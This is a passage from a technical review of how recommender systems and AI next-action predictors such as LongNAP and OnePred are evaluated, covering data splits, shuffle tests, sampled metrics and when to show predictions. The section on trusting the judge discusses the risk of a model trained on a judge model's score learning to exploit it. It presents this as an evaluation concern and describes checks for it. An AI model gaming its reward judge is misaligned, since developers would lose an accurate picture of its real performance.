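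The advantage of simple methods depends on the amount of data, though. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (Hidasi and Czapp, 2023) found that GRU4Rec beat a nearest-neighbour method by 5.7% on hit rate at 5 when both trained on a full log, but did 29.6% worse when both had only the last 14 days. Better training has also helped the networks since 2019. When *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) compared models on eight datasets, a version of SASRec trained with the full softmax was the strongest on average, and a nearest-neighbour method was often near the bottom. For an assistant with two weeks of logs, a neighbour method or a table of counts is probably still hard to beat.

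### Training data from the future

The most common way to divide a log into training and test data is leave-one-out, which hides each user's last action and trains on the earlier ones. It gives one test case per user and is easy to set up. But users' histories end at different times, so the model can train on some users' actions that happened after the ones it has to predict for others.

Suppose a company replaces its chat program in March, and a worker who leaves that week opens the new program as their last action. A model trained on logs up to the day before would have almost no examples of the new program. Leave-one-out also trains the model on months of colleagues' later use of the program, which makes the prediction much easier.

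Hidasi and Czapp estimated the size of this effect by counting the item-to-item transitions in the test data that also occurred in the training data. On two shop logs, the overlap was larger under leave-one-out than when they split the log at a date. A third log, which covered only 18 days, showed little difference, presumably because behaviour had not had time to change.

Splitting at a date prevents the leak, but Gusak and colleagues found that few researchers do it. Of 75 papers on sequential recommendation from 2022 to 2024, 77.3% used leave-one-out, and only 6.7% combined a split by date with next-item prediction. On a film log covering 20 years, leave-one-out spread the test cases over almost the entire period, during which a real service would retrain its model many times.

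A split by date still leaves open which of the later actions the model has to predict. Gusak and colleagues took as their reference the option closest to live use, in which the model predicts every action after the cut-off in turn, with all earlier actions as input. They trained 320 configurations of SASRec, BERT4Rec and GRU4Rec and checked whether cheaper tests ranked them in the same order:

| Action to predict | Agreement with the reference (Kendall's τ, NDCG at 10) |
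|---|---|
| one random action after the cut-off | 0.91 |
| each user's last action after the cut-off | 0.83 |
| each user's last action, no cut-off (leave-one-out) | 0.71 |
| each user's first action after the cut-off | 0.62 |
| all actions after the cut-off, as one set | 0.43 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of models that two tests rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. A τ of 0.71 means the tests rank roughly 85% of pairs in the same order.

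The first action after the cut-off is a poor test target because the cut-off usually falls between two sessions, so the model has to predict how a new session will begin. On a music service, the median gap before that action was about four days, compared with 14 seconds between actions overall. Leave-one-out did better when Gusak and colleagues compared only the best version of each model, ranking the models in much the same order as the realistic tests did. It may therefore be good enough for choosing between architectures, but it is riskier for choosing settings.

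Published papers often leave out details like these. Mancino and colleagues surveyed 517 papers and concluded that data splits with similar names can have different test conditions.

### Logs whose order carries little information

A sequence model can only benefit from order if the order of the log is informative. Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024), in *Does It Look Sequential?*, tested this on 15 datasets. They trained SASRec and GRU4Rec as usual, then randomly shuffled the history of each test user while keeping the hidden last item the same. If the model's accuracy hardly falls, it was not relying on order. These are some of their results for SASRec:

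| Dataset | Content | Change in NDCG at 10 after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 30Music | songs played | −92% |
| MovieLens-20M | film ratings | −61% |
| MegaMarket | shop visits | −45% |
| Beauty | product reviews | −43% |
| Steam | video games | −12% |
| Gowalla | places visited | −8% |
| RetailRocket | shop visits | −2% |
| Yelp | business reviews | +5% |

Klenitskiy and colleagues judged five of the 15 datasets to have weak sequential structure, including the last four in the table. They also examined 130 conference papers on sequential recommendation and found that 19% had used the Yelp dataset.

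Hidasi and Czapp had run a related test with partly opposite results. They replaced the recurrent part of GRU4Rec with an ordinary layer that keeps no running summary of the session, and retrained the model. On Beauty, this lowered the hit rate at 5 by only 0.7%, so the sequence seemed of little use. On RetailRocket, where shuffling had made almost no difference, the hit rate fell by 15%.

The worker's log suggests how both results could be right. A first-order Markov chain predicts the third action of the morning from the calendar alone and is right half the time. Shuffling "mail, calendar" puts mail last on half of mornings, and the chain then wrongly predicts the calendar, so its hit rate falls to 25%. But deleting mail from the history would not change the chain's accuracy. Shuffling can therefore lower accuracy just by changing which item comes last, and that may be what happened on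 Beauty. On RetailRocket, the earlier products may help while their order does not, as one would expect of people comparing products. The two teams also prepared their data differently, which could explain part of the disagreement. When Klenitskiy and colleagues kept more users with short histories, the loss from shuffling on a dataset of video games shrank from 38% to 6%.

A shuffle test can also detect an order that the users never produced. In MovieLens-10M, 27% of ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same user, and the file sorts these ties by item number, so two people who rated the same films in different orders can appear to have followed the same sequence. Hidasi and Czapp concluded that the sequential patterns in this dataset are artificial. The large loss on MovieLens-20M may have a similar cause. An assistant's developers can avoid the problem by logging each event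 with a precise timestamp and a sequence number.

### Ranking against a small sample

To save computation, many researchers have ranked the right item against about 100 random alternatives instead of the full catalogue. In *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, Krichene and Rendle worked out how this affects the scores.

Take an item that the model ranks 50th out of 10,000. It misses the top ten, so its hit rate at 10 is 0. A random alternative ranks above it with probability

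p = (r − 1)/(n − 1) = 49/9,999 ≈ 0.0049

Among 100 random alternatives, an average of 0.49 rank above the item, so its expected rank in the sample is about 1.5. It comes first 61% of the time. The sampled test counts it as a hit if it makes the top ten, and it misses only if at least ten of the alternatives come from the 49 better items. The chance of that is less than one in a billion.

If sampling raised every model's score equally, comparisons would still be valid, but it does not. Krichene and Rendle give an example with three recommenders, five test cases and 10,000 items:

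| Recommender | Ranks of the right item | Hit rate at 10, full | Hit rate at 10, sampled | MRR, full | MRR, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| B | 40, 40, 8437, 9266, 4482 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| C | 212, 2, 743, 5342, 1548 | 0.20 | 0.57 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

Recommender C is the only one that puts the right item in the top ten, yet it has the lowest sampled MRR, while Recommender A, which never does, scores highest on both sampled measures. With a small sample, moving an item from 101st to 100th place raises the score almost as much as moving it from second to first. Repeating the test with new samples does not remove the error, because the error is in the score's expected value.

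Sampling can also reverse the ranking of real models. Hidasi and Czapp compared two models on one shop log. The first was 8.1% ahead on hit rate at 20 when they ranked the full catalogue, but 4.7% behind when they used 100 samples. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* points out that BERT4Rec's lead over SASRec was also measured in a sampled test, where popular items were more likely to be in the sample. Sampling popular items makes the test harder, but Hidasi and Czapp found that it still doesn't recover the true rank.

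Krichene and Rendle suggest a correction for when sampling is unavoidable. If an item ranks s among m samples from n items, its estimated full rank is 1 + (n − 1)(s − 1)/m. With 100 samples from 10,000 items, first place becomes 1, second place becomes about 101, and no estimate can fall between them. The estimate is right on average, but it cannot distinguish an item ranked 5th from one ranked 50th. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, call this problem with short lists a "blind spot" and propose better estimators that they think can make sampling reliable.

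Sampling is often unnecessary. Hidasi and Czapp ranked 172,756 items for each of 887,369 test cases in under four minutes on one graphics card. A multiple-choice test, where a language model picks the user's next action from a few options, can have the same problem as sampling. If the wrong options are random, a high score is weak evidence that the model could have found the action without being given the options.

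### Agreement with fuller data and live users

Even a carefully designed offline test has no record of how users would have responded to items they never saw. In *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026) used two datasets for which researchers had collected many of these missing responses. For MovieLens, 51 users had rated their interest in a pool of films chosen by several recommenders. For KuaiRec, 1,411 users had watched nearly all of 3,327 short videos. Parajuli and colleagues ranked about 100 model configurations per dataset, first with an ordinary offline test and then with the fuller data.

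On MovieLens, the two rankings agreed weakly, with a Kendall's τ of at most 0.43, and at most 0.29 when the aim was to put films of great interest in the top ten. On KuaiRec, τ was negative in every variant, from −0.17 to −0.59, so models that did well in the ordinary test tended to do badly on the fuller data. The cause is unclear. The KuaiRec data had lost its time order, which ruled out a split by date, and some of the models treated viewing time as a rating. None of the models was a sequence model like GRU4Rec or SASRec, so these results are only indirect evidence about next-action prediction.

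Evidence from live users is more encouraging, though there is less of it. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran an experiment at OTTO, a German online shop. They trained one network with an adjustable balance between predicting clicks and predicting orders, and randomly assigned users to five settings of that balance. Over two weeks, the five groups saw recommendations about 26.5 million times. A setting with a 1% higher offline hit rate at 20 had about a 0.9% higher click rate, but the share of clicks that led to an order was about 0.2% lower.

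Wilm and Normann also tested a second offline measure, the share of clicked items in the model's top 20 that the user went on to order. It did predict live orders per click, and its product with the hit rate predicted the number of units sold. So the offline tests worked when they measured something close to the live outcome. Similarly, an assistant's offline hit rate might predict how many suggestions users accept, but it would be weaker evidence about whether their work gets done. The OTTO result comes from five settings of one model, so it does not show that an offline test can pick the better of two quite different models.

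### The case for and against offline tests

In *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong*, Said, Pera and Ekstrand (2025) object to the task of predicting the next click, because a system gets credit for finding what the user found anyway and none for finding something better that the user never came across. A system optimised for this task will tend to reproduce past behaviour, including the effects of whatever influenced that behaviour at the time. Statistical corrections for what an earlier system displayed do not solve the problem, because they cannot be used to evaluate a relevant item that the user was never shown.

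Hidasi and Czapp accept much of this criticism. They note that a perfect predictor of behaviour would recommend the items people were going to choose anyway. They defend offline tests mainly because the alternatives have serious problems too. A live test gives some users a worse system, can take weeks or months to produce a clear result, and cannot be checked by outsiders. In their view, how well a system predicts behaviour is loosely related to how well it performs live, so only large offline differences are informative.

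The objection matters more for some products than for others. A code editor that suggests the next edit mainly has to predict existing behaviour, and an offline test measures that fairly directly. For an assistant meant to notice things its user would miss, such as a cheaper television, the same test can at best rule out poor models of the user's routine.

### A test procedure for an assistant

Suppose developers have twelve weeks of logs and a fixed list of actions. They could test a predictor as follows:

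1. **Split by time.** Train on weeks 1 to 10, choose the settings on week 11 and test on week 12. Before the final test, retrain the chosen model on weeks 1 to 11. Gusak and colleagues found that this last step raised SASRec's NDCG on the Beauty data from 0.022 to 0.040.
2. **Hold out whole users.** Keep perhaps a fifth of users out of training and tuning entirely, and report week 12 separately for them and for everyone else. The held-out users' earlier actions can still serve as input. A large gap between the groups means that the model depends on having trained on the particular person, and that new users will get worse predictions.
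3. **Predict every action in turn.** Rank the full list of actions each time, and average the scores within each user before averaging across users, so that heavy users don't dominate. Leave out moments when a suggestion was on screen, because the suggestion may have caused the action.
4. **Run the baselines.** Include "repeat the last action", "most frequent action at this hour" and a table of transition counts.
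5. **Shuffle the history.** Do this once with everything shuffled, and once with the last action left in place. If only the first version lowers accuracy, the model is using the latest action but not the order of the earlier ones.

The worker's log is an example of why the baselines matter. On each of 20 unassisted mornings, the worker opens mail, then the calendar, then either the news site or the report, for a total of 60 actions. Suppose all 60 actions fall within the same hour of the day.

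| Baseline | Right predictions out of 60 | Hit rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| repeat the last action | 0 | 0% |
| most frequent action at this hour (mail, tied with the calendar) | 20 | 33% |
| transition counts | 50 | 83% |

A large neural network that scored 83% on this log would be no better than the table of counts. Neither could do better than chance on the one choice that varies. The developers should therefore also report accuracy at each step of the morning, which would be 100%, 100% and 50%.

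"Repeat the last action" fails for this worker, but it could do very well for a programmer who runs the tests repeatedly. Researchers often delete immediate repeats from shop logs because recommending the product someone is already looking at is pointless. In an assistant's log, a repeat may be a real action, so developers should keep it. They should also report a separate score for moments when the user switched to a different action, because a model can score well overall without predicting any changes.

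### When one action has many descriptions

All of these steps rely on exact matching, which fails when the action is a sentence, such as the next instruction to a coding agent.

Exact matching can rank a useless program above a model that predicts every intention correctly. Suppose a programmer wants to run the tests and is equally likely to phrase this in any of twelve ways. A model that predicts the intention correctly and suggests one of the twelve wordings will match the exact words only about 8% of the time. If 10% of all instructions in the log are just the word "continue", a program that always suggests "continue" will score 10%. Allowing ten guesses creates a different problem, because a model could use them all on wordings of one action and score better than a model that offered ten different actions.

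In *ORBIT*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a test from the browsing histories of consenting volunteers in the United States, which resemble an assistant's log more closely than film ratings do. The filtered data contained 12,282 page visits in 1,024 sessions. To protect privacy, they replaced each page with a similar one from a public collection of 87 million, and the model had to predict the replacement. A model could correctly predict that someone will compare prices for a tent but get no credit because it picked a different page about the same tent. Conventional recommenders did poorly on this test. A language model that wrote a search query for the next page showed more promise, probably because it could describe what the user wanted without having learned about that page.

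One solution is to sort actions into categories before testing, so that all twelve wordings count as "run tests". The score then depends on how broad the categories are. If "edit a file" is one category, a programmer's next action is easy to predict, but the prediction is of little use. Developers should therefore choose the categories before they see any predictions, and run the baselines on the same categories. They can sometimes compare commands by their effects instead, and count two as equal if both run the same tests. For free text, they can use another language model to judge whether two descriptions mean the same thing, though its mistakes will affect the score.

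## Predicting a person's next action on a phone or computer

Researchers were trying to predict what computer users would do next long before AI assistants existed. Early systems chose from a list of possible actions, such as the commands a person had typed before, and methods much like a recommender's worked fairly well. More recent systems predict actions described in ordinary sentences. This covers far more of what people do, but the predictions are harder to get right and to score.

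### Commands, buttons and apps

Users of the Unix operating system work largely by typing commands, such as "cd courses" to move to a folder. Madani, Bui and Yeh (2009), in *Prediction and Discovery of Users’ Desktop Behavior*, tried to predict the whole next command, including any file names. Their log covered 168 people for two to six months each, and the average person used about 470 different commands.

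Their method links each feature of the situation, such as the last command or the current folder, to the commands that have followed it, and gives each link a weight. After each command, the method shrinks the old weights, so that older behaviour gradually loses influence, and raises the weight of the command the user typed. In the simplest case, with one feature, it multiplies every weight by 0.85 and then adds 0.15 to the weight of the typed command. Suppose the links from the worker's calendar to the news site and to the report each have a weight of 0.5. If the worker opens the report, its weight rises to 0.575 and the news site's falls to 0.425.

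The method's first guess was right for 30% of commands, and its top five guesses included the right one for 51%. Listing the user's last five different commands, most recent first, scored 7.5% and 42%, so the method's advantage was mostly in picking a single best guess. The method could not predict commands that the person had never typed before, which made up about 17% of the total, so its accuracy could not exceed about 83%. The method also had to keep learning. For one scientist with about 8,000 commands, its accuracy eventually fell below that of the recency list if learning stopped after the first 2,000.

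Gorniak and Poole (2000), in *Predicting Future User Actions by Observing Unmodified Applications*, used longer stretches of history to predict actions in programs with buttons and menus. Their algorithm, ONISI, searches the log for earlier moments when the user had just taken the same actions in the same order as now. For each possible next action, it averages the lengths of the few longest matches that ended in that action. It then combines this average with how often users chose the action on that screen. In the paper's worked example, the three longest matches for an action have lengths of 2, 1 and 0, so the average is 1. The averages for all possible actions add up to 5, which gives this action a share of 0.2. Users chose it on 50 of 100 visits to the screen, a share of 0.5. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the action's score is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.23.

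ONISI is a nearest-neighbour method that takes the order of actions into account. In a program that taught students about search algorithms, it correctly predicted about 79% of some 2,200 actions, while choosing the most frequent action on each screen was right slightly less than half the time. Some actions were easy to predict because students often pressed the "Step" button many times in a row. But ONISI also distinguished students who stepped through each algorithm from students who only wanted to see its result. Both groups had just selected a new algorithm, so a model that used only the last action could not tell them apart.

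Phone apps are even more like a shop's catalogue, because many people use the same ones. *MISApp* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats next-app prediction as session-based recommendation, with a new session starting after a pause of more than 300 seconds. It scores every app much as Hidasi and colleagues scored the items in a shop, but uses a different encoder, which links apps that were one, two or three steps apart. On a log with 1,000 people and 2,000 apps, MISApp's first guess was right 54.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% for the most-used app. On a log with 87 apps, the figures were 84.0% and 30.2%.

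The most-used app is a weak baseline, though. People often look at a message and then return to what they were doing, so "go back to the previous app" is a more natural rule to try. Yang and colleagues do not report that rule separately, but they do report how well a list of the most recently used apps performs on people outside the training data. The first app on that list is the one already open. It is never the right answer, because they merged consecutive records of the same app. On the 87-app log, the list has a hit rate at 3 of 85.49% and an MRR at 3 of 42.08%. If a is the percentage of cases in which the second app is right and b is the percentage for the third, then

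a + b = 85.49 and a/2 + b/3 = 42.08

This gives a = 81.5. The same calculation for the other log gives 45.2.

| First guess, for people outside the training data | 2,000-app log | 87-app log |
|---|---|---|
| most-used app | 18.4% | 28.0% |
| previous app | 45.2% | 81.5% |
| MISApp | 54.6% | 81.5% |

On the smaller log, the neural network's first guess was no better than guessing that the person would return to the previous app, but on the larger log it was still about nine points better.

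### Describing actions in sentences

Knowing that someone will open a browser does not reveal whether they will shop or work. Earlier systems for recognising what a user wanted chose from short lists, such as 12 office tasks. In *SummAct*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) instead had a language model summarise a series of clicks in a sentence, which could describe an intention that was not on any list. They scored each sentence by turning it and a reference sentence into vectors and measuring how closely the two pointed in the same direction.

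SummAct mainly describes what a user is already doing. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein et al., 2026) uses the same kind of free-form description to predict what a user will do next. Given a person's last 16 actions, the system predicts the next eight, each as a short sentence.

The data come from an earlier project that recorded screenshots from the phones of 257 adults. Shaikh and colleagues chose 20 people who had used their phones for at least an hour every day for a month. The log runs for 28 days, from 16 March to 12 April 2021, and contains 1.9 million screenshots from about 1,800 hours of use. It includes banking and private messages, so the researchers processed it on secure servers.

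There were too many screenshots to label by hand, so a program called NAPsack removes near-duplicates and passes the rest, in batches of up to 60, to a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images). The model writes a caption for each action, such as "clicked the Downloads folder in the sidebar". For the 20 phones, this produced 359,219 actions, averaging about 15 seconds each. Eight predicted actions therefore cover about the next two minutes of use, a much shorter period than a morning briefing covers.

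The captions contain mistakes. Shaikh and colleagues tested NAPsack on half an hour of one author's computer use, comparing its captions with reference descriptions written by two authors. A language model rated the match from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The captions scored 0.70 when the captioning model received keystrokes and mouse events as well as screenshots, and 0.60 when it received only screenshots. The phone log has no keystrokes or mouse events, so 0.60 is probably the better guide to the quality of its captions. Shaikh and colleagues trained their predictor, LongNAP, on this log, so caption errors can affect both its training and its test scores.

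### How LongNAP makes a prediction

LongNAP starts from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a fairly small vision-language model with freely available weights. It has a memory of the user's earlier actions and of its own earlier notes about them. On one of the worker's mornings, it might go through these steps:

1. It receives captions of the last 16 actions and the screenshots for the latest two. From these it writes a short note about the present, such as "calendar empty, report due".
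2. It uses the note as a query for a keyword search of its memory. The search multiplies each entry's match score by exp(−0.5 × age in days), so an entry from yesterday keeps 61% of its score and one from a week ago keeps 3%. It returns up to five entries that differ from one another. One of them might record that the worker wrote the report on the last morning without meetings.
3. It writes a second, longer note that combines the present situation with what the search found.
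4. It predicts eight actions, perhaps beginning with "opens the report" and "scrolls to the summary table".
5. Once the worker has acted, a second language model, the judge, compares the prediction with the captions of what happened and gives a score from 0 to 1. That score is the reward.

In training, LongNAP makes four attempts at each prediction. Suppose the attempts receive rewards of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6, with an average of 0.35. Training makes the notes and predictions from the fourth attempt more likely because its reward is 0.25 above the average, and makes those from the other three less likely because their rewards are below it. LongNAP saves the second note from the best attempt in memory, where later searches can find it.

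A screenshot of the calendar might help distinguish mornings when the worker writes the report from mornings for the news, which the list of opened items could not do. If the worker writes the report on mornings without meetings, a model that can read the calendar can use that information, whereas a recommender that represents the calendar only by an item number has no record of the meetings.

### How accurate the predictions are

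Shaikh and colleagues first trained a separate LongNAP for each of the 20 people on the first two weeks of data. They chose settings on the third week and tested on the fourth, so the model could not train on future data. For comparison, they prompted Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash and the original Qwen model to make the same predictions, with and without relevant examples from the person's past. They also tried supervised finetuning, in which Qwen is trained to reproduce the captions of the next actions word for word.

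The judge scored every method's predictions. Two of the authors also made 300 comparisons, each time choosing which of two predictions was closer to what the person had done.

| Method | Judge's score | Share of human comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| LongNAP | 0.38 | 79% |
| Gemini with past examples | 0.27 | 59% |
| Gemini without examples | 0.26 | 55% |
| Qwen after supervised finetuning | 0.21 | 30% |
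| Qwen with past examples | 0.20 | 45% |
| Qwen without examples | 0.18 | 33% |

LongNAP had the highest score for each of the 20 people, and its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.04 to 0.17. The smallest lead was for a person who used the phone almost entirely to complete online surveys. For this person, LongNAP scored 0.46 and Gemini with past examples scored 0.42.

An example that scored 0.35 shows roughly what a score of 0.38 means. The predicted and actual actions both involved moving between a dashboard of experiment results and a chatbot, but few of the individual clicks matched. At 0.5 or above, the predicted and actual actions are mostly the same, though the details or order may differ. LongNAP scored at least 0.5 in 17.1% of cases when it made one prediction. When it made 20, at least one prediction reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases.

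Shaikh and colleagues estimated LongNAP's confidence by sampling 20 predictions and measuring how much they differed, because LongNAP does not give each possible action a probability as a softmax over a catalogue does. When the 20 were unusually similar, in roughly the top tenth of cases for that person, 25.9% of single predictions reached 0.5. When they varied most, 10.3% did. Confidence therefore helps identify better predictions, but about three in four of even the most confident ones scored below 0.5. Shaikh and colleagues also released SleepWalk, a demonstration in which an agent carries out the actions LongNAP predicts. At this level of accuracy, such an agent would often start on something its user was not about to do.

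LongNAP's advantage was smaller for people whose data it had not been trained on. In a second experiment, Shaikh and colleagues trained one model on ten people, used five more to choose settings and tested it on the remaining five. LongNAP averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.23 for Gemini with past examples, and the scores were equal for two of the five people. Models trained on those five people's own data had averaged 0.38. The two tests did not cover the same situations, but the difference suggests that two weeks of a person's own behaviour were more useful for prediction than the behaviour of ten other people.

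### Which parts of LongNAP help

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time for five people:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| full LongNAP | 0.38 |
| training examples in random order | 0.34 |
| no search of past entries | 0.32 |
| no written reasoning | 0.30 |

Each change lowered the average, but for two of the five people, removing the search or shuffling the training examples made almost no difference.

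In the random-order experiment, Shaikh and colleagues shuffled the training examples, which also disrupted the gradual build-up of memory. They did not shuffle the 16 actions within each example. The result therefore supports training in time order, but it does not measure how much the order of someone's recent actions helps to predict the next ones. The shuffle test from sequential recommendation would measure that, and anyone with the log could run it on LongNAP.

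Much of the gain probably comes from training on the judge's score, which all four versions of LongNAP did. For the same five people, supervised finetuning averaged 0.20, while LongNAP scored 0.30 without reasoning and 0.32 without search, so neither part accounts for the whole difference. Supervised finetuning trained on exact wording, which is a poor target when one action can have many captions. However, the comparison also uses the judge's score, so LongNAP was trained on the same measure used to evaluate it.

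### Whether to trust the judge

A language-model judge can give credit for the prediction "checks the experiment results" when the caption is "scrolls through the dashboard", whereas exact matching would give none. It can also give partial credit when the activity is right but the details are wrong. However, nobody can fully specify what a score of 0.38 means, and a model trained on the score may learn which predictions the judge scores highly as well as what the user will do.

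In this experiment, Gemini 3.0 Flash was the judge in both training and testing. LongNAP could adapt to the judge over up to ten passes through each training log. The competing methods had no such opportunity, though Gemini may have benefited from scoring its own predictions. Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge that longer training might lead a model to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

The human comparisons support the main result, since LongNAP won 79% of them. They give less support to the small differences the judge found, because the judge ranked supervised finetuning slightly ahead of the other two versions of Qwen and the people ranked it last. Both people were also authors on the paper, so outside annotators would have provided a more independent check.

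In *OnePred*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of whether training on a judge's score distorts that score. Their model predicts a chatbot user's next message, and three language models from different companies judge its predictions. Like Shaikh and colleagues, they use the same judges for the reward and the final score, but they also had five annotators rate 250 examples from each of three test sets. If the trained model had learned to exploit the judges, its human ratings should have been clearly lower than its judge scores. They were slightly higher, at 45.0 against 44.0 out of 100. Three judges are probably harder to exploit than one, so this doesn't rule out distortion in LongNAP's result, but it makes a large distortion less likely.

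A more basic omission is that Shaikh and colleagues' paper has no frequency or recency baseline in its main text or appendix. All the comparison methods are language models. Rules such as "repeat the last eight actions" or "predict this person's most common actions at this hour" would be easy to test. They might work well for the person who filled in surveys. In another of the paper's examples, an author switches between a cricket match and a dashboard of experiment results, and repeating the recent pattern would predict much of this correctly. LongNAP may well beat these rules, since Gemini was given the last 16 actions and could have repeated them. But on the 87-app log, a simple rule matched a neural network that had seemed far better than its weakest baselines.

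The sample also limits the result, since it included only 20 people, all daily phone users in 2021. Of the 19 with demographic records, 14 were women and 16 identified as white. Apps and habits have changed since 2021, and the log covers only phone use, so it provides little evidence about a day of office work. However, 0.38 may underestimate what the method can do, because Shaikh and colleagues used a small base model and stopped training some models while validation scores were still rising.

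### Predicting the next message to a chatbot

Many assistants cannot see the screen and must work from the conversation alone. OnePred was built for this setting. After each exchange, the model updates a summary of what the user seems to be trying to do, limited to 500 tokens (pieces of text). It predicts the next message from that summary and the latest exchange. This takes about 650 input tokens per turn regardless of the conversation's length, while a model that rereads the whole conversation needs more than 14,000 by the fourteenth turn.

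The judges rate each prediction from 1 to 5, and Chen and colleagues convert each rating s to a score out of 100 with (s − 1)/4 × 100. Their best system, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro with the running summary, averaged 47.9, equivalent to a rating of about 2.9. A rating of 3 means that the prediction has the right topic but the wrong question.

Even that score applies only to the more predictable messages. Before testing, Chen and colleagues had language models remove conversations in which the user's last message could not reasonably be guessed, for example because the user suddenly changed the subject. Where possible, they shortened a rejected conversation to end at an earlier message that was predictable. A product cannot filter out unpredictable messages before users send them, so its average accuracy would probably be lower.

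More history helped only a little. Gemini scored 43.2 with just the latest exchange, 45.3 with the full conversation and 47.9 with the summary. On conversations from a commercial chatbot, the full conversation gave a slightly lower score than the latest exchange alone (40.8 against 41.2). The chatbot's long answers may make the useful parts of the history harder to find.

Some of what determines a user's next message is not in the conversation. In *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), 1,058 people talked to chatbots about tasks of their own choosing and privately noted why they sent messages and what they thought of the replies. Adding these notes to the input improved predictions of the users' behaviour by a relative 41.7%. Leading language models had difficulty inferring the same thoughts from the conversation. Writing down a reaction may influence what someone types next, so the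 benefit could be smaller in ordinary use. Still, a stronger model might not make up for the missing information, and asking the user might be more effective.

### What carries over from recommendation

The order of actions is still useful for prediction, at least over short stretches. On the 87-app log, predicting a return to the previous app, which depends entirely on order, was right almost three times as often as predicting the most-used app. ONISI's long matches also captured information that the last action alone did not. There is less evidence for sentence-length actions, because neither LongNAP nor OnePred has been tested with only the recent history shuffled.

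A person's own history carries over more clearly. Madani and colleagues' method learned each user's commands separately, and LongNAP did much better when trained on data from the person it had to predict. Both studies also suggest that a predictor needs regular updating, because Madani and colleagues' method lost accuracy when it stopped learning and LongNAP's search strongly favours recent days. Shaikh and colleagues have released an online version of LongNAP, called PowerNAP, that labels new actions and trains on them continuously.

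The most useful idea to borrow from recommender systems may be their source of labels. A recommender's developers do not need anyone to annotate the right answer, because the user's next click provides it. LongNAP's reward comes from the user's next action in the same way, with a judge model to handle differences in wording. These labels take little effort to collect and are specific to each user, but they record only what the user did. As Shaikh and colleagues note, a habitual procrastinator may not want an assistant that helps with procrastinating.

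Recommender systems choose from a fixed catalogue, which makes it easy to check an answer and attach a probability to it. There is no such catalogue when predictions are written as sentences, so LongNAP needs a judge to check an answer and 20 sampled predictions to attach a probability to it.

Recommender systems learn an item's appeal from many users, an approach that only partly works for predicting a person's next action. It works for apps, because many people use the same ones. MISApp's first guess on the 2,000-app log was as accurate for new people as for those in its training data. The approach helped little with captioned actions. When Shaikh and colleagues finetuned Qwen on ten people's captions and tested it on five others, it scored 0.17, compared with about 0.16 without any finetuning. Training on ten million people might still help, and an assistant company could have logs on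 that scale. For now, the closest substitute these systems have for data from many users is the text on which the language model first trained. Given only a person's last 16 actions, Gemini scored 0.26, more than two-thirds of what LongNAP achieved after two weeks of training on that person.

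## Deciding when to show a prediction

Most of LongNAP's predictions were wrong in some important way, so an assistant that displayed them all would often interrupt people for nothing.

A recommender with a page to fill usually doesn't have to decide whether to show a prediction. If a film site's home page has room for twenty titles, the site will show twenty, and the model only has to put them in a good order. A poor choice in fifteenth place does little harm, because the viewer scrolls past it. A code suggestion, however, appears where the programmer is typing, and a card from a personal assistant may arrive in the middle of other work. In these cases it is often best to show nothing. A ranking isn't enough to decide when, because some item is always at the top, even if its probability is only 5%. The assistant needs the probability and a way to weigh a needless interruption against a missed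 chance to help. Recommenders face the same choice when they send phone notifications.

### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treats this choice as a problem of expected utility. Its example is LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft Outlook that estimated the probability p that someone reading an email wanted to schedule a meeting, and could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment. The user either wants the help or does not, and the system either acts or does nothing, so there are four possible outcomes. Each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1.

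Here are some invented utilities for showing the worker a card that links to the report:

| | Worker wants the report | Worker does not |
|---|---|---|
| show the card | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| show nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The expected utilities are

show: 1.0p + 0.6(1 − p)

show nothing: 0.4p + 0.8(1 − p)

An unwanted card costs 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and a missed chance to help costs 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. Setting the two expected utilities equal gives the threshold

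p* = cost of interruption / (cost of interruption + cost of missed help) = 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25

The assistant should show the card when p is above 0.25. If p is 0.5, it shows the card.

The threshold changes with the situation. If the worker is on a call, an unwanted card might have a utility of 0 instead of 0.6. The loss from interrupting is then 0.8, so the threshold rises to 0.57 and the same forecast no longer justifies showing the card. If the worker is in a hurry, missing a chance to help does more harm, so the threshold falls.

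Horvitz added a third option, asking the user. Asking usually annoys people less than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one. Suppose asking has a utility of 0.9 if the worker wants the report and 0.7 otherwise. The best choice is then to do nothing below a probability of 0.17, to ask between 0.17 and 0.5, and to act above 0.5.

The rule requires the probability that the user wants help, which logs don't record directly. LookOut estimated it by counting an email as relevant if the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading it. It also learned how long people looked at emails of different lengths before turning to the calendar, so it could wait until they had finished reading.

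Some recent evidence suggests that timing matters. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional programmers spent five days using an assistant that offered unprompted advice on code quality. They engaged with 52% of offers that came just after they had committed their changes (saved a finished piece of work to the project's history), but dismissed 62% of those that came mid-task, after they had declined an AI edit. The offers also differed in content, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

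### Measuring the costs in seconds

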